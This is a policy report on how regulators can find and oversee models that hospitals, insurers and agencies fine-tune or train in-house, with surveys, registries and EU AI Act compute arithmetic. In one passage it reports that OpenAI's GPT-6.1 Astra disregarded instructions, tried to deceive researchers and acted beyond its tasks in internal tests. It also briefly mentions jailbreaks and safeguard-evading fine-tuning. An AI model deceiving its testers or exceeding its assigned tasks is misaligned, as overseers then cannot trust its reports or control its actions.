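# Overseeing AI safety when hospitals, insurers, logistics firms and governments build their own models

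## How organisations build their own models, and how frontier labs are overseen

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Training the most capable general-purpose models costs so much that only a few companies, called frontier labs, do it. Governments and outside experts concerned with AI safety have focused mostly on these labs.

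Many other organisations now have their own models. A hospital group, insurer, logistics firm or government department is often a sector incumbent, an established organisation that holds data others lack. It can take a general-purpose model, called the base model, and train it further on its own records. The company that trained the base model is the upstream developer, and the organisation that changes it is a downstream developer. If the incumbent uses the result only internally, it has an in-house model, which outsiders may never hear of. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) estimated that there were thousands of downstream developers and expected the number to grow. An overseer, meaning a regulator or anyone else whose job is to keep these models safe, faces a different task with these developers than with a handful of labs, and much of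 that task depends on how the incumbent got its model.

### Five ways for an incumbent to get a model

The cheapest way to adapt an existing model is to leave its weights unchanged. Staff write standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and they connect it to a store of the organisation's documents. When a claims handler asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It takes ordinary software work and no training, and the model retains nothing between requests. *Small but mighty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes RAG as effective at smaller scales but more of an "add on" than a way to make a model better at a whole class of problems.

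Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as ten thousand past claims with the decisions that experienced staff made on them. To save money, an organisation can freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, each large table of weights W stays fixed and the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide, together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is 0.8% as many. The result is a small file that an engineer can attach to the base model or remove.

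Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The dataset may be no larger, but the computer has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight while it trains, commonly about 16 bytes per weight in all, against 2 bytes just to run the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, that means roughly 1.1 terabytes instead of 140 gigabytes, so the organisation needs a cluster of specialised chips and people who can operate it. It is still cheap beside the original training. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training had. Most of the post-training improvements in that work, which also included better prompts and the use of tools, raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. (Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training.)

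Continued pretraining trains a base model further on its original task, predicting the next piece of text, using a large body of private material such as decades of clinical notes. The organisation usually has to fine-tune the model again afterwards, because this training teaches it vocabulary and facts but does little to help it follow instructions. Training from scratch starts from random numbers instead of an existing model, and requires data, chips, staff and months of work.

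These methods need very different amounts of compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights, full fine-tuning on 20 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹. Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is 750,000 times as many as the fine-tuning.

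| Method | Who holds the weights | Who can see the model in use | Upstream safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieval, on a rented model | Upstream developer or its cloud partner | The incumbent and, as far as the contract allows, the provider | All of them: trained-in refusals, filters, monitoring, the power to close the account |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Upstream developer or its cloud partner | The same two parties | Filters, monitoring and account closure; refusals may weaken |
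| Added-weight fine-tuning of a downloaded model | Incumbent | Incumbent | Only the refusals, perhaps weakened; removing the added file brings the original back |
| Full fine-tuning of a downloaded model | Incumbent | Incumbent | Only the refusals, perhaps weakened throughout |
| Continued pretraining of a downloaded model | Incumbent | Incumbent | Little to rely on; the incumbent has to test and rebuild |
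| Training from scratch | Incumbent | Incumbent | None, since no upstream developer exists |

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

The options in the table differ more in where the weights are stored than in cost. In hosted fine-tuning, the organisation uploads its examples to a provider, which trains the model, stores it and runs it for every later request on its own computers. The provider can inspect the examples, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and cut the customer off. These checks can fail, and researchers got harmful training past them in a study of GPT-4, but someone outside the organisation can at least look at what it is doing.

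An organisation using an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented servers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they have published the weights. They can't see a hospital's copy, patch it or recall it. The hospital can see more of the model than it could through a hosted service. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer with the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes. NVIDIA's *How Open Models Give Enterprises and Nations AI They Can Trust* uses the same point to promote open models, saying that organisations can inspect them and test them privately without sending data to a third party. NVIDIA makes chips and the open Nemotron models, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the technical claim is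 correct. The best evidence an overseer could get about an in-house model is therefore inside the organisation that built it.

### Why incumbents build, and why many still rent

Upstream developers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt their models to every trade, and they have never seen most of the relevant records. An insurer's files on which claims turned out to be fraudulent, for example, aren't on the public internet. Organisations that hold such records therefore have a reason to adapt models themselves, and the research firm Forrester expects those with the largest distinctive datasets to gain most. It lists several that have already released models built on open weights, including Thomson Reuters for legal and tax work and the insurer Travelers, whose TravelersLLM supports underwriting. Other reasons are lower and more predictable running costs and the ability to work at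 sites with poor connections.

The evidence that organisations gain from building their own models is promising but thin. CMS cites two cases from the Financial Times. In one, a hedge fund trained a model on the workflows of its own investment staff and cut errors by almost 30% compared with frontier models, allegedly at a fourteenth of the cost. In the other, developers fine-tuned Kimi 2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for legal work and matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. CMS interprets that figure as a share of the cost of training a frontier model, but it seems more likely to mean the cost per run, since NVIDIA reports a saving of at least tenfold per run for a model by Harvey, a legal AI company. NVIDIA's wording also suggests that Harvey trained on its own benchmark, in which case the score overstates the model's ability.

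Renting is still the default. Specialised models have tended to fall behind as soon as the next general model came out, and an organisation that fine-tunes has to repeat the work or keep using an ageing model. Forrester calls the flow of custom models "still a relative trickle" across most enterprises. It also cites software companies that gave up on broader models of their own. Databricks stopped work on its DBRX model because it cost too much, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model in favour of other companies' models. CMS adds two concerns that hospitals and ministries would share: the strongest open base models may come from China, and staff may not want to teach a model the judgement that makes them employable.

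### What frontier labs publish, and who tests their models

Oversight of the frontier labs developed piecemeal, and much of it still consists of documents that the labs write about themselves. In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a lab publicly states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do if its models reach them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a coming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under its framework, being unable to rule out critical capabilities was enough to trigger these measures, even though OpenAI had not shown that Astra had them. Earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated "High", a lower level,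 according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026).

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or similar document describing how it tested the model and what it found. For GPT-6 Astra, released to the public in September, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI also described monitoring the model's written reasoning and having its own staff and outsiders test for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

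The same month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model reportedly disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that it fell short of the company's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). This is good evidence that internal testing can halt a valuable product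 weeks before launch, but weaker evidence for oversight in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

Outside evaluators supply some of the missing independence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs voluntary tests of models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access since 2024, and many other leading labs joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Few in-house models will ever get this much testing.

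The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and secure them. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models too, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Lawmakers, including the EU's, often use training compute to decide which developers face the heavier duties. Compute is useful for this, according to Tech Policy Press, because developers can measure it, know it before training starts and need expensive hardware to reach the threshold. But Tech Policy Press also notes that fine-tuning can change what a model does while adding almost nothing to the compute total.

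### The executive order and the June 2026 withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days precede the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Under a separate clause, none of this may be read as authorising mandatory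 licensing.

The test is based only on cyber capability, so a model that misjudges drug doses would not qualify, however much harm it did. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as operators whose computer systems need defending, not as organisations that might build their own models.

Three days after the signing, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) complained in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order set up the framework of a workable regime but did not make it mandatory. Even without a mandatory regime, the government intervened within a week. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check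 each user's nationality in real time.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable. It replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt all new releases. It also repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. In late June, officials restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US companies and agencies, and by 1 July both models were available again to their respective users. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

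OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a company that has watched a rival lose its main product will treat a request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same view in June. Both make a strong case about how the labs behave, but the legal position is less clear. A contributor to Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly frustrate any permit scheme without a statute behind it. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers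 and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect testers like the UK's institute.

### The assumption underneath

All these arrangements assume that dangerous capability is concentrated in a few firms that an overseer can name, visit and stop. That is a fair assumption for frontier labs. The Center for American Progress names three US leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and five other companies behind them, two of them Chinese. Testers can gain access to most of the American ones. Customers worldwide lost access to two models because of a letter to Anthropic. Williams and colleagues add that upstream developers are a sensible place to start because they have the money and staff to act on what an overseer asks.

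None of this fits an insurer running a fine-tuned copy of Kimi. The insurer need not appear on any list, no tester has been invited to examine its model, and a letter to the upstream developer would not stop the insurer's copy from running. Even a mediocre model can do damage by wrongly refusing thousands of claims.

The two kinds of oversight differ mainly in norms, evaluation capacity, incident reporting and legal reach. The labs have published frameworks that journalists and rivals can hold them to, while a logistics firm may have only a general IT policy. Experts can spend thousands of hours testing one model such as Fable, but it isn't feasible to test thousands of in-house models that thoroughly. Incident reporting is easier for a company that hosts its own model. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, whereas evidence of a hospital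 model's mistakes may be scattered across patient files. Authorities can now, at least in practice, get a lab's model switched off, while their power over an in-house model depends on which laws apply to the organisation and to what it uses the model for.

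## Finding out who is building models

Overseers of frontier labs start with an almost complete list of those labs. The Center for American Progress could name eight leading companies without special access, and those companies announce their models because they want people to use them. A hospital has little reason to announce a model that only its own staff use, and nobody appears to keep a general list of organisations that build models for internal use.

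Before drawing up such a list, an overseer has to decide who counts as a builder. Two hospitals may both say they "developed" an AI tool when one wrote instructions for a rented model and the other fine-tuned a downloaded copy. Only the second changed any weights, and a list of names wouldn't show that difference. Each entry should also give the base model and its version, how the organisation adapted it, who holds the weights, where the model runs and which decisions it affects. Existing counts each supply one or two of these facts, and most were started to measure something else.

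### The 2025 hospital survey

US hospitals are the best-documented group. In 2025 the American Hospital Association (AHA), their trade body, sent its information technology survey to the chief executives of 6,175 hospitals and asked that the person who knew most about the subject complete it. Between April and October, 2,351 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 55%. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2,203 that had answered the AI questions and had complete background data, weighting their answers to represent hospitals nationally.

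They estimated that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. (The article gives 66% for predictive AI in one place, but this looks like a mistake, because its main table and conclusion give 69%, and 66% is the share of hospitals using both kinds.) The AHA also asked who had developed the tools, and hospitals could choose more than one answer.

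| Who developed the tools | Hospitals using generative AI | Hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor of the hospital's electronic health records | 61% | 74% |
| Another outside developer | 85% | 68% |
| The hospital itself ("self-developed") | 29% | 55% |

The question didn't define "self-developed". Richwine and colleagues say it could include building a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) but most likely means modifying commercial ones, for example through prompt engineering (writing better instructions). An unknown share of the 29% therefore have not trained a model. Hospitals could also answer "public domain", which might have included some open-weight models, but the article doesn't report how many did.

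The 55% for predictive AI is even harder to interpret, because the AHA's definition includes older statistical tools such as APACHE IV, a formula that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. A hospital that fitted its own readmission formula ten years ago would count as a developer. Such a formula can also harm patients, but it has no base model or upstream developer.

A rough count of hospitals is still possible. If 2,351 replies make up 55% of eligible hospitals, there are about 4,300 in total. Multiplying 77% by 29% gives 22%, or roughly 950 hospitals with some generative AI they built themselves. The same calculation for predictive AI gives 38%, or about 1,600. Many of the 950 may only have written prompts, so the number that have changed a model's weights is probably much lower.

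The number of separate builders must be lower still, because 71% of hospitals belong to a multi-hospital system and each hospital answered the survey for itself. A single tool built by a system with twenty hospitals could be counted twenty times. Among hospitals using generative AI, those in systems were about 23 percentage points more likely to have developed some themselves, after adjustment for size, ownership and other differences. If the unadjusted gap is similar, about nine in ten of the 950 belong to systems. If five hospitals on average share each system's tool, the 950 hospitals represent about 270 builders. If ten share it, they represent about 180. Both sharing figures are guesses, but in either case a national regulator could probably contact every builder individually.

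Other choices, such as which hospitals to include, affect the estimates less than the uncertainty about what "self-developed" means. Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, used the same survey with a somewhat different sample of hospitals and put generative AI use at 80.1%, a difference of three points.

Surveys are also slow for a field that is changing quickly. Richwine and colleagues published a year after the AHA stopped collecting answers. They compare the 77% with 32% in 2024, but the 2024 figure apparently covered only tools integrated with the record system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use still nearly doubled in a year.

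### What insurers disclose

To find out which insurers are building models, an overseer has to rely mostly on what companies choose to announce. The clearest case is TravelersLLM, which the US property insurer Travelers (2026) presented on 30 June. The company said that its own engineers and data scientists built the model and trained it on millions of company documents. According to its careers site, there were more than 3 million documents, and the model is part of TravAI, a tool for employees. In the company's tests on tens of thousands of insurance questions, the model consistently beat commercial models on quality, cost and speed. Its uses include underwriting, claims and customer service, according to a post by the chief technology officer, Mojgan Lefebvre, reported in Carrier Management.

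That is more than most companies disclose, but it leaves out most of what an overseer would want. Travelers doesn't name the base model, if there is one, or give the model's size, the training method, the rival models or the scores. Forrester lists TravelersLLM among models built on open weights, which Travelers neither confirms nor denies in its announcement. "Trained on millions of documents" could describe either fine-tuning or continued pretraining. It is also unclear whether the model influences decisions to refuse claims or only helps staff find the right guideline, which is the difference that matters most to policyholders.

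In February, Travelers (2026) launched a voice assistant that uses OpenAI's models to take calls from customers reporting car damage. Because Travelers both builds models and uses another company's, a list that sorted companies into builders and customers would misclassify it, so an overseer needs an entry for each model and its use.

Headlines can mislead about who is building models. *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the company hasn't finished building or deploying ALLIE, which stands for "Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem". Tom Wilson, the chief executive, described it to financial analysts as a further step for a company that already runs 250 "highly sophisticated analytical models". He also said that Allstate uses only internal language models, so that competitors can't benefit from its data. "Internal" could mean a model that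 Allstate trained, an open-weight model on its own servers, or perhaps a vendor's model in a private cloud account. Someone compiling a list from the trade press might record one new model, when the correct number could be zero or several.

Both insurers were speaking to investors, customers or possible recruits. A company that doesn't need to impress any of these groups can build a model without announcing it.

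Model building is less well documented in logistics. No public count comparable to the hospital survey seems to exist for freight and warehouse companies, and there is no logistics equivalent of the TravelersLLM announcement. The training methods are available to these companies, though. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), a study of hospital notes, cites earlier work that used the same training method to forecast supply-chain disruptions. An overseer who wants to know whether a large carrier has done something similar would have to ask the company.

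### What governments count

Governments can order their own agencies to report their uses of AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, requires federal agencies to list these uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers planned, piloted, deployed and recently retired uses, whether the agency built the system or bought it.

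The inventory is organized by use case, meaning a specific situation in which an agency uses AI. Several use cases may share a model, and a single use case may involve more than one. Agencies must say whether they bought the system or developed it in-house, and describe any data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate it, but they don't have to name the base model. If a serious fault were found in a popular open-weight model, OMB couldn't search the inventory for the agencies that had built on it, except where an agency had mentioned the model in a free-text answer.

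OMB also allows agencies to report collectively on twenty common uses, such as summarising long reports or generating code. It exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and much basic and applied research. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page says the department is building foundation models for science, energy and security, but refers readers elsewhere for details.

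The totals for US federal AI use cases are less reliable than they look. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 3,611 at 56 agencies, a rise of 105%. The growth rates differ mostly because the higher one is based on a 2024 total of 1,757, while the lower one implies about 2,130. NASA reported 425 use cases, a rise of roughly 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said the overall increase probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, as well as the jump at NASA.

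The inventory is even weaker on who built the systems, because most entries for 2025 give no details of how the system was developed. Contractors were involved in about 63% of the 1,600 or so that do, and agencies developed the other 600 or so entirely by themselves. Among fully deployed systems, the purely in-house share drops to 28%. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on agencies' own staff, or that agencies may manage to build prototypes but then need vendors to put them into service. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* put the in-house share of all use cases at about half for 2024, but too many 2025 entries lack this information for the two figures to show a trend.

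A legal duty to report doesn't ensure complete reports. In 2025, more than 85% of federal agencies' deployed "high-impact" AI uses lacked some of the required information on managing risks. An earlier audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all their AI requirements, including preparing an inventory. These gaps occurred even though OMB has direct authority over the agencies. A regulator that asked thousands of private companies for the same information should expect more gaps.

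### Models trained on patient records

England's experience with a model called Foresight suggests that checking who has applied for patient data may not be a reliable way for an overseer to find builders, even though health services often control access to that data. Researchers at two London universities trained Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people, and NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes it as a way to predict health outcomes. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that it is based on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. All the work took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a restricted computing system in which both the model and the data stayed "under strict NHS control" (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

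Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported in June that NHS England had paused an in-house AI project after doctors objected. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it hadn't known that the project was using family doctors' records, which the NHS had collected for research on COVID-19. The model should have been among the easiest in-house models to find, since one public body held the data, the computers and the weights.

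In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint meant for the UK's data protection regulator, the privacy campaign group medConfidential explains how this could happen. NHS England keeps a public register of the projects that use its data. According to the complaint, the register had a 2020 entry for a broad programme on heart disease and COVID-19. Foresight began under that programme in 2023 and never got its own entry. The group also found no mention of the model in the minutes of the independent panel that normally reviews such projects. After questions arose, NHS England sent the programme's other pending projects to the panel, which declined to support most of them.

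This account comes from an organisation that strongly opposes the project. But the doctors' surprise and the pause both support its main point, that a register of data access can miss a model when the builder already has permission to use the data for something else. Most hospitals and insurers wouldn't appear in such a register, because they train on records they already hold. In Foresight's case, publication didn't supply the missing information. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a 2026 preprint on the project contains no outputs from the model because the team hadn't asked for any to be checked for release before the pause.

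Vendors of health-record software can build models on a similar scale. One of them, Epic Systems, supplies 53% of the hospitals in the AHA analysis. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models that Epic trained with Microsoft researchers and others on the histories of 118 million patients. The data came from a pool that 310 health systems contribute to. Comet reads a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and generates possible continuations. If 20 of 100 continuations include a stroke within three years, it estimates the risk at 20%. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models trained for each task, but it did worse at predicting outcomes for patients with high cholesterol.

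Comet would be easy to record wrongly, because an engineer inspecting its files might take it for a derivative of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epic used Qwen2's architecture (its internal design) but started from random weights, so Comet has no upstream developer. The largest version has 1 billion parameters and took about 1.4 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 0.2% of the number for the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section. If Epic offered Comet's predictions to its customers, hundreds of hospitals could depend on a model that none of them had built.

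Some hospital systems train models from scratch. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) presents RAVEN, which researchers trained on the records of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Outsiders know about RAVEN because its developers wrote a paper. Research papers help identify academic hospitals that build models, and they often contain technical details that companies leave out, but they are no help in finding organisations that don't publish.

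A hospital can also get a capable model with much less work. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* describes adding a small LoRA file to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records. The developers used earlier notes as the question and later notes about the same patient as the answer, so nobody had to label examples by hand. In a retrospective test on this one dataset, the resulting model clearly beat the original and slightly beat GPT-5, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on a ward. The method matters to someone compiling a list of model builders because every hospital with a few years of notes already has the main thing it requires.

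### Counting derivative models

Another approach is to count the models derived from each base model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Developers added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000.

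These numbers are a good measure of how widely people build on Qwen, but not of how many organisations do. They include fine-tuned models and LoRA files, but also quantisations, which are compressed copies that need less memory and add no new training data. One enthusiast can upload dozens of versions. The numbers also leave out models that their builders keep private. Foresight couldn't be included, and an insurer has good reason to keep a model trained on its claims files private.

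| Way of counting | What it counts | Builders it misses | What makes the number too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Organisations that say they developed a tool | Those that don't reply, or whose respondent doesn't know | Prompt writing; one shared tool that many hospitals report |
| Mandatory inventory | Uses of AI | Exempt bodies, and everyone outside the inventory's reach | One model with several uses |
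| Register of data access | Approved projects | Organisations that train on their own records; new work under an old approval | Projects that train no model |
| Public derivatives | Uploaded files | Anyone who keeps a model private | Compressed copies, hobby projects and repeated versions |

An overseer would find more of the organisations building models by working from lists of organisations than from lists of models. Hospitals and insurers generally need a licence to operate, and government agencies are easy to enumerate, so most of the contact details are already on record. A short compulsory questionnaire could ask each organisation whether it has changed any model's weights and, if so, which base model it used, how it changed the weights, where the model runs and which decisions it affects. Asking about weights avoids the AHA's problem with the term "self-developed". A separate question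 could cover prompts and retrieval, which can also do harm. Parent companies should answer once for all their sites. Logistics firms would be harder to cover, since many of them have no regulator with a comparable interest in their software.

### Many builders, few suppliers

In one sense, overseers may not face the large number of independent builders assumed so far. Most hospitals that use generative AI still get at least some of it from outside developers. In England, where Foresight remains paused, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was due to reach more than 500,000 health staff by October 2026, according to Digital Watch's *NHS England expands AI assistant rollout to more than 500,000 staff*. For ordinary office work, at least, one vendor can reach far more staff than any in-house project.

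The organisations that do build their own models also depend on a few base models. Qwen, Llama, Kimi and gpt-oss account for most of the named open-weight examples so far. If the overseer is worried about a flaw in the base model, such as a hidden weakness that survives fine-tuning, testing a few popular models thoroughly could protect thousands of organisations.

Hosting may be concentrated too. An organisation that chooses an open-weight model can have a company such as Fireworks or Together AI store and run it. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running the models themselves. That would help an overseer, because a host knows who its customers are, which base model each started from and whether they have fine-tuned it. A few hosts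 could therefore supply much of the missing list if the law let a regulator ask for it.

The evidence for this is still weak. The 95% is the company's own figure, and it measures traffic, so a few very large customers could account for most of it. The customers may also be software companies rather than hospitals. Hosts can see that an insurer runs a fine-tuned model, but they may not know whether it drafts emails or decides claims. Large users make this harder because they run many models at once. On Vercel's gateway, which passes customers' requests on to different models, teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average.

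Models built on the same base can also behave differently. Two insurers can start from the same version of Qwen and train it on different past decisions. If one of them used to refuse too many claims from a certain neighbourhood, only its model is likely to learn to do the same, and testing Qwen wouldn't reveal that. Hosts also know nothing about a builder that runs its model on its own machines. Meta had no access to the patient data behind Foresight, and no commercial host ran the model, so an overseer couldn't have learned from Meta or a host what it was trained on or what it was for. NHS England could have provided this information, but it didn't list Foresight in its own register.

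## Checking whether frontier-model laws cover a fine-tuned model

Once an overseer has found an insurer that fine-tuned a downloaded model on its claims files, the next step is to check whether the laws written for frontier labs apply. The main ones are the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three rely heavily on training compute, so much of the checking is arithmetic. In-house models are rarely covered, although one of the EU's thresholds is low enough for a large builder to reach.

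### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't explain when an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

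The check starts with the base model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The Stack reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold, so a popular base model will usually qualify. Epic's Comet probably doesn't, because its training used too little compute and it doesn't generate language.

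An organisation that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models differently.

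An example shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below this line. All the figures are assumed. An insurer downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The insurer then trains every weight on 3 million documents of 2,000 tokens each and goes through the whole set three times. The Commission accepts the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, for many language models, which gives:

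- original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- the one-third threshold: 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- fine-tuning tokens: 3,000,000 × 2,000 × 3 = 1.8 × 10¹⁰
- fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The insurer is below the threshold by a factor of about 280, so the 30% error the Commission allows in these estimates doesn't change the result. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, leaving only the number of training tokens to compare. To exceed the threshold, the insurer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. With three passes over the data, that means about 830 million documents.

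If the insurer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of one of its general thresholds. For a base model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is only 4.4 times what the insurer used. The insurer would cross that threshold if it trained on about 13 million documents instead of 3 million. A customer could therefore become a provider because the upstream developer didn't disclose its compute. This shouldn't happen often with open-weight models, since their developers often publish enough for an estimate.

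The one-third figure is only an indicator. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that factors other than compute could also show that a change is significant. In principle, a small fine-tuning run with drastic effects could make the insurer a provider, but this seems unlikely in practice.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it describes solely by the one-third rule. It also acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently qualify.

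When a hospital fine-tunes a model through the upstream developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case whether the hospital or the developer made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Orrick also notes that the Commission hasn't said whether repeated modifications add up. If they do, the insurer would need about 280 rounds of the same size to reach the threshold.

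### What a modifier has to do if it crosses the line

A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter duties than the original developer. It must document its changes for regulators and anyone who builds on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but only for the data it added. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these duties, but an insurer that keeps its weights private couldn't claim the exemption.

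The duties are much heavier if the base model posed systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

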